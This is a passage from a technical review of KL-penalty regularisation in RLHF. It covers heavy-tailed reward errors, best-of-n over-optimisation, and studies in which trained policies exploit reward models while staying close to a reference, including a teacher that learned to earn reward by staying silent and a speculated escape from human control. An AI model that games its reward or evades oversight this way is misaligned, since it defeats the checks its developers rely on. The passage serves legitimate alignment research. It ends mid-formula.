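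A penalty proportional to C removes the dependence on the trained policy. If training maximises estimated reward minus βC, then

shortfall ≤ ε√C_good + βC_good + (ε√C_trained − βC_trained).

The expression in brackets is at most ε²/(4β), however large C_trained is, because βC_trained eventually outgrows ε√C_trained. Setting β to ε/(2√C_good) makes the whole shortfall at most 2ε√C_good. This is eight times the lower bound that applies to every algorithm, so no algorithm can improve on it by more than a factor of eight.

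With a KL penalty, the expression in brackets becomes ε√C_trained − β KL, and the same argument fails. If the reference probability of policy A's rare response falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the square root of C rises from 100 to 100,000, while the KL divergence rises only from 1.06 to 2.44 nats. No fixed β can keep the penalty as large as the possible error. If rewards have a limited range, the error stops growing when it reaches that range, but a guarantee that allows for an error that large rules nothing out.

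In the chi-squared argument, the best β depends on C_good and ε, which developers don't know. When Huang, Zhan and colleagues state their result in terms of the number of comparisons, it also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the true reward. They attribute this to the Bradley–Terry model, in which people almost always make the same choice once the gap in reward is large, so each comparison reveals little about the size of the gap. For rewards between 0 and 1 the factor is modest, and unlike the probability ratios under KL, it doesn't grow when β shrinks.

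### What KL regularisation can guarantee

Several theoretical papers reach more favourable conclusions about the KL penalty. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares RLHF, which trains on the policy's own samples, with DPO. If all the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the KL-regularised policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β nats. The paper assumes that no policy within this limit makes any response more than K times as likely as it is under the reference. The trained policy's shortfall is then at most a constant times K × ε, even if the reference covers more distant policies badly. DPO has no such guarantee unless the reference covers every policy, because its loss constrains the policy only on the responses in the dataset.

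The result then depends on the size of K. Song and colleagues note that K is always finite but can be exponentially large, so a bounded KL divergence is not enough by itself to guarantee accurate rewards. They suspect that RLHF with a KL penalty cannot succeed under single-policy coverage, because KL is too weak to produce pessimism. Both their favourable result and the criticism by Huang, Zhan and colleagues depend on how large probability ratios can be.

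Their experiments suggest that a KL penalty can help even when it is too weak to give a worst-case guarantee. They added a KL penalty, estimated on the policy's own samples, to DPO and trained small models to summarise Reddit posts. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the KL divergence from 45 to 27 nats and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42% to 46%. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the divergence fell from 69 to 49 nats and the win rate rose from 44% to 50%.

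Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) go further in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, arguing that a KL-regularised learner needs no added pessimism. Their method fits a reward model by maximum likelihood and uses the KL-optimal policy for it, without lowering the rewards to allow for uncertainty. With rewards between 0 and 1, every policy the method could produce keeps each response's probability within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference. All-policy coverage therefore holds as long as the comparisons cover the reference policy's own responses. The number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the optimum grows as 1/ε, so halving the error takes twice the data. In ordinary offline learning it grows as 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times the data.

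But the number of comparisons in their theorem also contains the factor (6/β) × exp(2/β + 1), which is about 120 when β is 1 and about 79 billion when β is 0.1. The theorem gives a sufficient number of comparisons, and far fewer may be enough in practice. In their simulations, which let the learner collect new comparisons as it went, the simple method did nearly as well as more elaborate ones. The simulations set β to 1, so no response could become more than 2.7 times as likely as under the reference.

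The result also measures success in a particular way. The target is the highest value of the regularised objective, J, which is true reward minus the KL penalty. The formula for J from the derivation of the optimal policy gives

J(π_opt) − J(π) = β KL(π ‖ π_opt),

where π_opt is now the optimal policy for the true reward. Close to π_opt, this divergence grows with the square of the error in the rewards. An error half as large costs a quarter as much, which is why these methods need less data.

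A policy can have zero shortfall in J and still have a low true reward. Suppose the reference policy gives a good response 10% of the time, and that the good response has a reward of 1 and every other response has a reward of 0. With β at 1, π_opt gives the good response 23% of the time. A learner that reaches π_opt has zero shortfall in J, but its true reward is 0.23, compared with 1 for a policy that always gives the good response.

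To turn a guarantee about J into one about true reward, we have to add β times the KL divergence of the policy we want to match. The policy that always gives the good response has a KL divergence of log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. To guarantee a true reward within 0.1 of that policy's, β must be below 0.043, and the factor in Wu's theorem is then more than 10²². Wu and colleagues prove that learning is easy when the penalty is strong and counts as part of the goal. This does not contradict Huang, Zhan and colleagues, who compare policies by true reward and need β to be small.

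Adding pessimism can avoid the exponential factor. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) subtract a margin of error from each estimated reward before they apply the KL formula. The shortfall in J is at most 1/β times the squared error in the rewards, averaged over a policy somewhere between the learned one and the optimal one. In general, the data would have to cover every such policy. If the estimates are never too high, however, the average over the optimal policy is at least as large, so the data only need to cover that one. Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the amount of data needed, which has the coverage of the optimal policy as a factor. For penalties like chi-squared, they need neither the margin nor any coverage condition, though the penalty is still part of the goal.

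A similar result holds when the two policies in the KL divergence are swapped, as they effectively are when GRPO puts the k3 estimator in the loss. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) again combine the penalty with pessimistic reward estimates and obtain the faster rate in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*. They find that the advantage disappears when the penalty is weak.

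Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, locate the point where this happens for the ordinary KL penalty. They study problems with a limited number of contexts and options, where the learner observes noisy rewards directly. Let M be the number of contexts times the number of options times the largest probability ratio of the optimal policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the smallest achievable shortfall in J after n observations is M/(βn) when β is above √(M/n), and √(M/n) when β is below it. If M is 100 and n is 10,000, the boundary is at β = 0.1. The shortfall is about 0.01 at β = 1, rises to about 0.1 as β falls to the boundary, and stays there however weak the penalty becomes. The algorithm that achieves this is cautious because it subtracts a margin based on the number of observations, like the pessimistic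 rule for bandits, and not because of the KL penalty.

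## Reward errors with heavy tails

A small KL divergence limits how far the estimated reward can be from the truth only if large errors are rare enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when large errors are more common than that, a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL divergence close to zero, with no gain in true reward.

### Light and heavy tails

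The tail of a reward distribution is the probability of a reward above x, for large x. The tail is *heavy* if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve:

exp(sx) × P(reward > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every s > 0.

A tail that is not heavy is called *light*. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, as does any distribution with an upper limit. Distributions whose tails follow a power of x, such as 1/x², have heavy tails.

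Suppose P(reward > x) is exp(−x) for one reward model and 1/x² (for x above 1) for another. The first gives a reward above 10 about once in 22,000 responses and a reward above 20 about once in 485 million. The second gives a reward above 10 once in 100 responses and above 20 once in 400. For the second model, doubling even an extreme threshold makes rewards above it only four times rarer.

A language model's rewards cannot strictly have a heavy tail, because texts of limited length are finite in number and one of them must have the highest reward. Kwa and colleagues call a tail effectively heavy if the rewards get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well over that range.

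### A high proxy reward at almost no KL cost

Kwa and colleagues prove in their first theorem that, for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution whose mean is as high as we like and whose KL divergence from the first is as small as we like.

The proof constructs one. Pick a high threshold t and a constant c, and raise the total probability of rewards above t to c/t. Keep the relative proportions the same above the threshold, and likewise below it. Rewards above t average more than t, so the mean rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is at most about

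(c/t) × log [1 / P(reward > t)].

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases while the gain in the mean remains.

The table applies this to the 1/x² tail, which has a mean of 2. Rewards above t average 2t, so setting c = 10 raises the mean by about 20.

| Threshold | Probability under the reference | New probability | Rise in mean reward | KL divergence (nats) |
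|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 20 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 20 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 20 | 0.00015 |

For the exponential reward, which has a mean of 1, raising the mean by 20 requires a KL divergence of at least 20 − log 21, or about 17 nats. A higher threshold doesn't help. Giving rewards above 10,000 a probability of 0.2% also raises the mean by 20, but it requires 20 nats, because log [1/P(reward > t)] is now t. The second theorem shows more generally that, with a light tail, a limit on KL divergence also limits the mean, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the limit does.

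The coverage coefficient is about 101 in every row of the table, so it detects the change that KL misses. But limiting it is guaranteed to bound the gain in proxy reward only if the reward has finite variance, and with a 1/x² tail the variance is barely infinite.

The third theorem extends the first to language models. The reward depends only on the finished text, so we can multiply the reference policy's probability of each response by a factor that depends only on its reward. The KL divergence between the new policy and the reference then equals the divergence between their reward distributions. The penalised objective therefore has no maximum, whatever the value of β. The derivation of the optimal policy fails because the normalising constant Z, the average of exp(reward/β) under the reference policy, is infinite.

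The pessimistic reading of the penalty fails for the same reason. It relies on a lower bound on true reward that contains the term β log E_ref[exp(h/β)], where h is the size of the reward error. If h has a heavy tail, this term is infinite at every β, so the bound is vacuous for every policy.

### What happens to true reward

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward (they call it utility) and X is the error. Suppose V has a light tail and the errors give U a heavy one. The third theorem implies that there are policies whose proxy reward grows without limit while their KL divergence from the reference policy shrinks to zero. The second theorem, applied to V, implies that their true reward approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good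 once it becomes a target.

The name overstates the result. These policies behave like the reference almost all the time, so they mostly miss the improvement that training was meant to bring. They don't necessarily count as reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, which requires true reward to fall below the base policy's. The harm from the rare extreme responses depends on what they are, which the theorem doesn't cover.

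The fourth theorem gives the opposite result for errors that have a light tail and are independent of true reward. As β approaches zero, the true reward of the optimal policy then grows without limit, provided that V itself has no upper limit. The reason is visible in the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies each response's probability by

exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β).

If X is independent of V, the second factor is the same on average for good responses as for bad ones. The distribution of true reward therefore ends up exactly as it would if we had trained on V itself. The errors waste part of the KL divergence, but they don't reduce the gain at a given β. (The formula needs Z to be finite. For the exponential reward above, that holds only when β is greater than 1, so letting β go to zero requires a tail thinner than exponential, such as a normal one.)

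The contrast also appears without KL regularisation. Kwa and colleagues consider keeping only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, assuming that error and true reward are independent. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, the average true reward of the kept responses returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. This is because a very high proxy reward then nearly always comes from a very large error, which carries no information about quality. In their simulations of best-of-n sampling, with n up to 65,536, true reward kept rising when the error was normally distributed. In five of six settings with moderately heavy-tailed error, it began to fall once n reached roughly 100 to 1,000.

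In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) assume that true reward has an upper limit and that the error is independent of true reward. They find that as n grows, the true reward of best-of-n approaches that limit if the error is normally distributed, returns to the reference policy's average if the error is heavy-tailed, and levels off in between if the error has an exponential tail. The return to the average can be very slow. In simulations up to n = 512, true reward was still rising for one error distribution with an only slightly heavy tail, although it must eventually fall.

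### Whether training would find these policies

Kwa and colleagues prove that bad policies exist, but note that training may not find them. The objective has no maximum, so the outcome depends on the path training takes. They think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence both grow, in which case true reward may grow too.

They are more worried about a KL budget, such as the one that Ziegler and colleagues' adaptive controller maintains. Suppose a policy can vary the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error, and how large that error is. Once the exploits supply most of the proxy reward, making them rarer reduces that reward a lot, while lowering ordinary quality reduces it only a little. A policy that has to stay within the budget would then do so by lowering the quality of its ordinary answers. The argument is informal, and they present its conclusion only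 as likely.

Training also has to sample an extreme response before it can reinforce it, but the danger doesn't depend on responses too rare to sample. In one test, Ziegler's team trained on two million responses. In our 1/x² example, that many draws from the reference would include a reward above 10,000 only about 2% of the time, but they would include about two rewards above 1,000 on average. Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 to 1% adds 20 to the mean with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats, still about 200 times less than the same increase requires under the exponential tail.

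A reader raised a related objection in a comment on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a May 2024 forum post that gave an earlier version of the argument. The post originally said that it could be impossible to tell such a policy from the base policy by its behaviour. The reader objected that rewards large enough to distort training would stand out as outliers in the training record. The response conceded the point and changed "impossible" to "difficult", but added that the remaining concern was future forms of reinforcement learning whose rewards people cannot inspect in this way.

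An upper limit on the reward rules out the extreme case but not milder ones, such as the earlier million-to-one example, where the highest score was only 10. Clipping can also introduce error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose true returns have heavy tails. If its reward is clipped, the agent has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

Most experiments showing the effect in language models so far have made the tails heavy on purpose. Kwa and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy with PPO, treating a reward model's score as the true reward and adding a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They used an adaptive KL penalty and did not clip rewards. Midway through training, the answers were reasonable but used "the" more than usual. By the end, the policy was filling its answers with the word, and the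 proxy reward had passed one billion. This failure is much more visible than the one in the theorem, where the policy barely changes.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) raised the size of each proxy score to a power and kept its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561, but the ranking of responses stays the same. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and a KL penalty, and used a stronger reward model as the gold standard. With the transformed scores, gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. When they replaced KL with Rényi divergences, which penalise large probability ratios more heavily, gold reward levelled off.

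Part of this difference may come from the strength of the penalty. The coefficient stayed at 1 while the transformation made large scores far larger, and Rényi divergence is at least as large as KL divergence at the orders they used. Their theoretical guarantee for Rényi divergence also doesn't cover power-law tails, such as our 1/x² example.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Each scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 2 7B-chat. These texts are closer than random tokens to what a reference policy produces.

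The team checked for heavy tails with probability plots and the Hill estimator. The plots set the sorted scores against those expected from a normal or exponential distribution, and a heavy tail appears as a bend at the top end. The Hill estimator divides each of the highest scores by the next score below that group, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the tail follows 1/xᵃ, the estimate settles near 1/a (0.5 in our example) as the number of scores in the group varies.

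The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores on the Llama texts were close to normal. The Hill estimate for Starling's scores on those texts never stabilised. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier on the exponential plot and a Hill estimate near 0.2 for part of the range. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the tails are probably light for a realistic reference policy.

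Random sampling reveals little about the far tail, so the team also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The highest-scoring sequences were only a few points above ordinary text and were extremely improbable under Llama. A policy that produced the top one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward, while its KL divergence from Llama would rise by about 13 nats. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it cannot rule out better ones.

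These tests measured the reward, not its error. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed reward is strong evidence of light-tailed error, since the inference fails only if two heavy tails cancel. Zhang and colleagues say that common open reward models often look light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on. But in an experiment where training exploited a weakness in a public reward model, the upper tail of the scores grew heavier than normal under a KL penalty, without any artificial transformation. A reward that is light-tailed on the reference policy's responses may therefore not stay light-tailed as training changes the policy.

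*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) applied a version of the Hill estimator to 1,024 responses for each of 500 prompts and found tails ranging from light to heavy. By "heavy" it means that many responses score near the top of a scale from 0 to 1. No distribution on that scale is heavy-tailed in Kwa's sense, so the result does not contradict the finding of light tails.

Light tails have not prevented reward hacking. Huang and colleagues also tested an OpenAssistant reward model based on Pythia 1.4B, apparently the one that Kwa's team found to be close to normal. Using it to choose the best of 8,192 answers from Mistral-7B lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 12% relative to the reference policy, while a stronger reward model, ARMO-RM, raised it by 64%. When Huang and colleagues plotted ARMO-RM's scores for one problem, the highest-scoring wrong answer was below the highest-scoring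 right one, so best-of-n with a large enough n would always be correct. This is only one problem and doesn't test tail weight, but it suggests that where the wrong answers fall in the distribution matters more than its overall shape.

### Light tails with dependent errors

Light-tailed, independent errors cannot explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, but their main explanation is that error and true reward are not independent. The features that lead a reward model to overrate a response by a wide margin may well also make the response bad.

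The independence assumption is also hard to weaken. Kwa and colleagues describe an error that averages zero at every level of true reward and always has a light tail. True reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of true reward at 0, but it is 1, because the better responses keep an advantage among equally noisy ones. Either limit is finite, whereas under independence true reward would improve without limit.

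Gui and colleagues prove a more general version for best-of-n. If the reward model's error is normally distributed but its spread depends on true reward, then as n grows, best-of-n converges on responses at the quality level where the spread is largest. If those responses are bad, best-of-n eventually does worse than choosing at random. In one of their simulated failures, the reward model still ranked pairs of responses correctly about 83% of the time.

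Real reward models often have this kind of error. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used recent reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems covered mathematics and code. Correct answers had higher average scores, but incorrect ones often had the larger variance. If both sets of scores are normal, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

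n = exp [(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

If the means are one point apart and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, this is about 260. It rises to about 270,000 if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.2. Yano and colleagues add that a heavy tail in the overall scores can be harmless if correct answers dominate the tail.

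We can use the same numbers to work out the effect of a KL penalty with such a reward model. Weighting normal scores by exp(score/β) multiplies a group's total probability by exp(mean/β + variance/(2β²)), so the variance term outweighs the mean term as β falls. If the reference policy is right half the time, the optimal policy behaves as follows.

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Share of correct answers |
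|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 65% |
| 0.3 | 8.0 | 38% |
| 0.2 | 21.5 | 3% |

Every distribution in this example has a light tail, yet accuracy rises and then collapses, much like the gold scores in Gao's experiments. A large enough β prevents the collapse, which it could not do if the errors had heavy tails. The β needed depends on how the spread of scores differs between right and wrong answers.

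Checks on small samples can miss the problem. Gui and colleagues sampled 32 answers per prompt across 65 combinations of task and reward model and found few failures, all in code generation. They prove that the top scores have almost no effect on best-of-n until n is large enough to reach them. A fault confined to the top 0.01% of scores has a 0.3% chance of affecting a best-of-32 choice and a 63% chance at n = 10,000. A policy trained with a KL limit of 10 nats could draw all its answers from that top 0.01%, because this requires a KL divergence of only 9.2 nats.

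## When the reference policy is only an imitation

The reference policy has errors too, not just the reward model. It is a model trained to predict what certain people would write, such as the contractors who wrote InstructGPT's example answers. The KL penalty measures distance from this model, not from the people it imitates. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a policy can stay close to such a model while behaving in ways those people never would. This could happen even if the reference policy represented the reward model's training data perfectly.

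### Close to the model but not to the people

The paper's simplest example is a coin. Suppose the trusted people never produce heads, the imitation produces heads 1% of the time, and the policy is an exact copy of the imitation. The KL divergence of the policy from the imitation is zero, and that of the people from the imitation is 0.01 nats. But the divergence of the policy from the people is infinite, because the policy sometimes produces heads and the people never do. This can happen because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which guarantees for ordinary distances that two points near a third are near each other.

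The gap remains if people produce heads very rarely rather than never. If they produce heads once in a million times and the policy does so half the time, the policy's KL divergence from the imitation is 1.6 nats, while its divergence from the people is 6.2 nats.

The cause is the direction of the divergence. Training a model to predict people's text minimises KL(people ‖ model), which penalises the model heavily for missing something people do but only lightly for adding something they don't. Training on the reverse divergence would discourage such additions, but it needs a teacher that can report probabilities, which another language model can do and a human contractor can't. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) studies four ways of learning from a teacher under this divergence, and in all four the teacher reports probabilities for its own actions or the student's.

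### A cheap switch in a new situation

More data would shrink the error in the coin example, but it would help much less in situations that the imitation has never encountered, which are the subject of Cohen and colleagues' main theorem. The theorem uses an idealised predictor called Solomonoff induction, which assigns a weight to every computer program that might be generating the people's actions. Each program's initial weight is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, and the predictor then updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

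Suppose that some event has never happened in the record. Take any program that predicts the people well, and write a second one that copies the first until the event happens and from then on does whatever earns nearly the maximum reward. Up to the event, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of past data can favour either. The second is merely longer. If the extra code takes Δ bits, it still has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first when the event happens. The same trick works for every program, so the predictor as a whole gives the reward-seeking behaviour at least 2^(−Δ) of its weight, and

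KL(reward-seeking policy ‖ imitation) ≤ Δ × log 2 ≈ 0.69Δ nats.

The theorem as printed divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which makes the bound looser but not false. If Δ is 20, the switch adds at most 14 nats to the KL divergence over the whole remaining episode, regardless of its length. The first odd actions are evidence for the programs that switch, so the imitation soon assigns high probability to more odd actions.

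The extra code has to describe the event, the reward function, a target level of reward and a search for actions that reach it. Its length doesn't depend on how the people being imitated behave. A policy can also copy the reference without incurring a KL penalty until something simple and unprecedented happens, then use its whole KL budget at once. A broader concern in the paper is that a capable agent might get the most reward by escaping human control, which the people it imitates would never do.

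A longer record only helps by leaving fewer simple events that are still new. But reaching a given step counts as an event, and it is a simple one if the step is a round number. When the record grows from a million steps to a billion, the next power of ten goes from 10⁷ to 10¹⁰, which takes hardly any more code to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

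How much this matters for real models depends on the size of Δ, which the theorem doesn't specify. Cohen and colleagues call the fixed part small, since it covers a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. But even 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, gives a bound of 69 nats. That would pose no threat under a budget of 10 or 20 nats, but Song and colleagues measured divergences of 45 and 69 nats in ordinary DPO-trained summarisers. Also, no computer can run Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalise well because they approximate its preference for short programs, but concede that results about the ideal predictor may not carry over.

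A limit on total variation distance would be worse than one on KL, because a policy could move, say, 10% of its probability to the highest-scoring action however rare that action was. Cohen and colleagues, who don't conclude that KL is the wrong measure, prove that under a total variation limit only reward-maximising actions gain probability, even if the reference is a perfect imitation. A chi-squared penalty could discourage the sudden switch much more strongly than KL does, since with Δ at 20 the coverage coefficient can be as high as a million. But it would not penalise the policy in the coin example, which equals the imitation and so has a coefficient of 1.

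### Total KL and KL per token

The KL divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. A switch to new behaviour that adds 14 nats in the first few words averages 0.14 nats per token over 100 tokens and 0.0014 over 10,000, so the average looks more harmless the longer the policy keeps up that behaviour. A limit of 0.04 nats per token allows a total of 400 nats over 10,000 tokens. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think in terms of the total.

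*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), which trains models to answer questions across languages, averages the penalty over tokens instead of summing it. With a fixed β, a summed penalty grows with the length of the answer and can push the model towards short answers, while an average makes β easier to tune. That is a fair reason to average, but averaging also shrinks the penalty for a one-off switch in behaviour as the answer gets longer. A team that averages the penalty can still record the total.

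### The teacher that stopped talking

To test the idea, Cohen and colleagues set up written conversations between a teacher and a student. The student was Mixtral, an open language model, without further training. The teacher was a policy trained by PPO on top of Mixtral, and Mixtral was also the reference policy. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. A conversation ended after 256 tokens.

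They first tried a fixed penalty per token, but it either failed to restrain the policy once the policy had found a high-reward strategy or, when set higher, stopped it from learning at all. So they built a hard budget into the policy. At each token, the network sets how much of the remaining budget to use, and the program mixes the network's distribution with Mixtral's in the proportion that gives that KL divergence. Three runs had a budget of 20 nats per conversation. Four had 10 nats, and the team discarded one of these because its policy earned much less reward than the others.

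An empty reply from the student counts as neutral, so it scores 0.5 while using very few tokens. If a friendly exchange takes 40 tokens and scores 1, a conversation can total about six points, whereas empty exchanges of 8 tokens each would total sixteen in the same number of tokens.

The policies drifted towards this strategy, in which the teacher says nothing and the student says nothing back. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy used most of the budget in the first few turns, and staying silent after that used almost none. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies. With 10 nats, it used nearly its whole budget on the same change but couldn't produce silence every time. The team then doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budgets, which halved the KL allowance per token. Empty turns were about as frequent as before with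 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of pairs in which it chose the first-named model, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat policy against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat policy against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat policy against 10-nat policy | 17.7% | 14.3% |

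Cohen and colleagues also argue that the policy had moved further from real teachers than from Mixtral. If a policy always shows some behaviour, its KL divergence from another distribution is at least log(1/p), where p is the probability of that behaviour under the other distribution. A divergence of at most 10 nats requires p to be at least e⁻¹⁰, about one in 22,000. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher repeatedly say nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the policy is more than 10 nats from real teachers, although its KL budget kept it within 10 nats of Mixtral.

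This argument is weaker than it looks, because the 10-nat policy only partly succeeded in staying silent. If half of its conversations showed the behaviour, a divergence of 10 nats would be compatible with a frequency of one in two billion. Also, nobody counted such conversations in Mixtral's training data. In general text, a blank worksheet with the headings "Teacher" and "Student" may not be unusual.

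The reward was also crude, since giving half a point for silence encourages this result. A policy held close to real teachers might have exploited the same reward in some other way. No run measured distance from real teachers, so the experiment can't separate errors in the imitation from errors in the reward. The judge was a single model that was already old in 2024, though a better one seems unlikely to prefer the silent teacher. The paper also acknowledges that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its being the best way to earn reward, so the experiment doesn't test whether reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple.

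The experiment does show that training can steer a predictive model into a simple pattern with little KL divergence, and that the model then continues the pattern by itself. This did not require heavy-tailed reward errors, since every reward was between 0 and 1.

### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to replace the reference with a more cautious imitation. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) had already described one. The imitator keeps a list of models of the person it imitates, weighted by how well they have predicted that person so far. It discards any model whose weight is less than a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns to it. Where the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder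 is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

Suppose two models remain. One gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the other gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The imitator uses the lower of the two probabilities for each action, so it chooses A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.2, never chooses C, and asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. Using the lower probability applies the reasoning behind a lower confidence bound to the reference policy instead of the reward.

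The guarantee assumes that the initial list includes a correct model of the person, with prior weight w. If α is less than δw, that model survives every round of discarding with probability at least 1 − δ. If it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Every ratio of policy probability to reference probability is therefore at least as large with the imitator as the reference as with the person, and so is the KL divergence. A policy within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person. In the coin example, the imitator would give heads a probability of zero, so no finite KL budget would allow a policy that might choose heads.

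The drawback is that uncertainty uses up the KL budget. In the example with three actions, a policy that always acts for itself has a divergence of at least log(1/0.8) = 0.22 nats per decision, which adds up to at least 22 nats over a hundred decisions. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the policy decline to act, ideally by passing the decision to a person.

How often that happens is hard to predict. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* proves that the cube of the probability of asking, summed over all steps, has a finite expected total. This allows requests to continue indefinitely while becoming rarer. The bound on the total is the number of actions times (24/w + 12)/α³, which is about 5 × 10¹⁹ for two actions, a w of one in a thousand and an α of one in 100,000. In the paper's toy example, the imitator asked far less often than this bound allows. It had about half a million candidate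 models and learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help 487 times on average, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left.

A language model is a much harder case. No list of models is likely to include an exact description of the people who wrote its training text, and setting α requires an estimate of w. The calculation is also intractable, so Cohen and colleagues could not test the remedy. They suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

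*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that does run on existing models. It draws an output from one of several models at random and accepts it with a probability that depends on the probabilities all the models give that output. For three models, two of them assumed safe, the acceptance probability is the average of the two lowest probabilities divided by the average of all three. If an unsafe model gives an output a probability of 0.3 and the other two each give it one in a million, the method accepts it about once in 100,000 times. After R rejections it abstains. The risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the two safest models, whichever those are. In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a card number in its pictures. The method never returned such a picture, and it abstained on 37%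 of prompts with R at 1 and on none with R at 4. The method is less promising for long text, because even harmless language models may rarely give the same wording similar probabilities.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the agent also works with a known set of candidate policies, but it asks for help when a situation is too unlike those it has seen. The paper proves that the agent's performance approaches its mentor's while its requests become rarer. However, progress can be very slow. If describing a situation takes ten numbers, halving the guaranteed average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps, and describing a language model's situation takes far more than ten.

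Even a perfect cautious imitator would limit what a policy can achieve. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a LessWrong thread about the paper, one reader objected that the plan works only until we want an AI to do something we couldn't do ourselves. Another replied that if we can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation, we can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. The first reader answered that we can extrapolate rewards further than normal behaviour. We can recognise a cure for malaria as good even if it involves steps that no person would have thought to take.

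## Good policies that the penalty excludes

A pessimistic method can reject a good option because too little data supports it, and a KL penalty can likewise exclude any good policy that is far from the reference. Xu and colleagues call this over-pessimism. To test for it, they made the reward model itself pessimistic and then trained a policy without a KL penalty.

### Lowering the reward model's scores for its own choices

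Their method, PET (pessimistic reward fine-tuning), adds a step between reward modelling and reinforcement learning. It looks for a reward model r that still predicts the human comparisons well but gives the lowest possible scores to the responses that best-of-n sampling selects with it. It minimises

E[r(best-of-n response)] − E[r(reference response)] + κ × (prediction loss on the comparisons),

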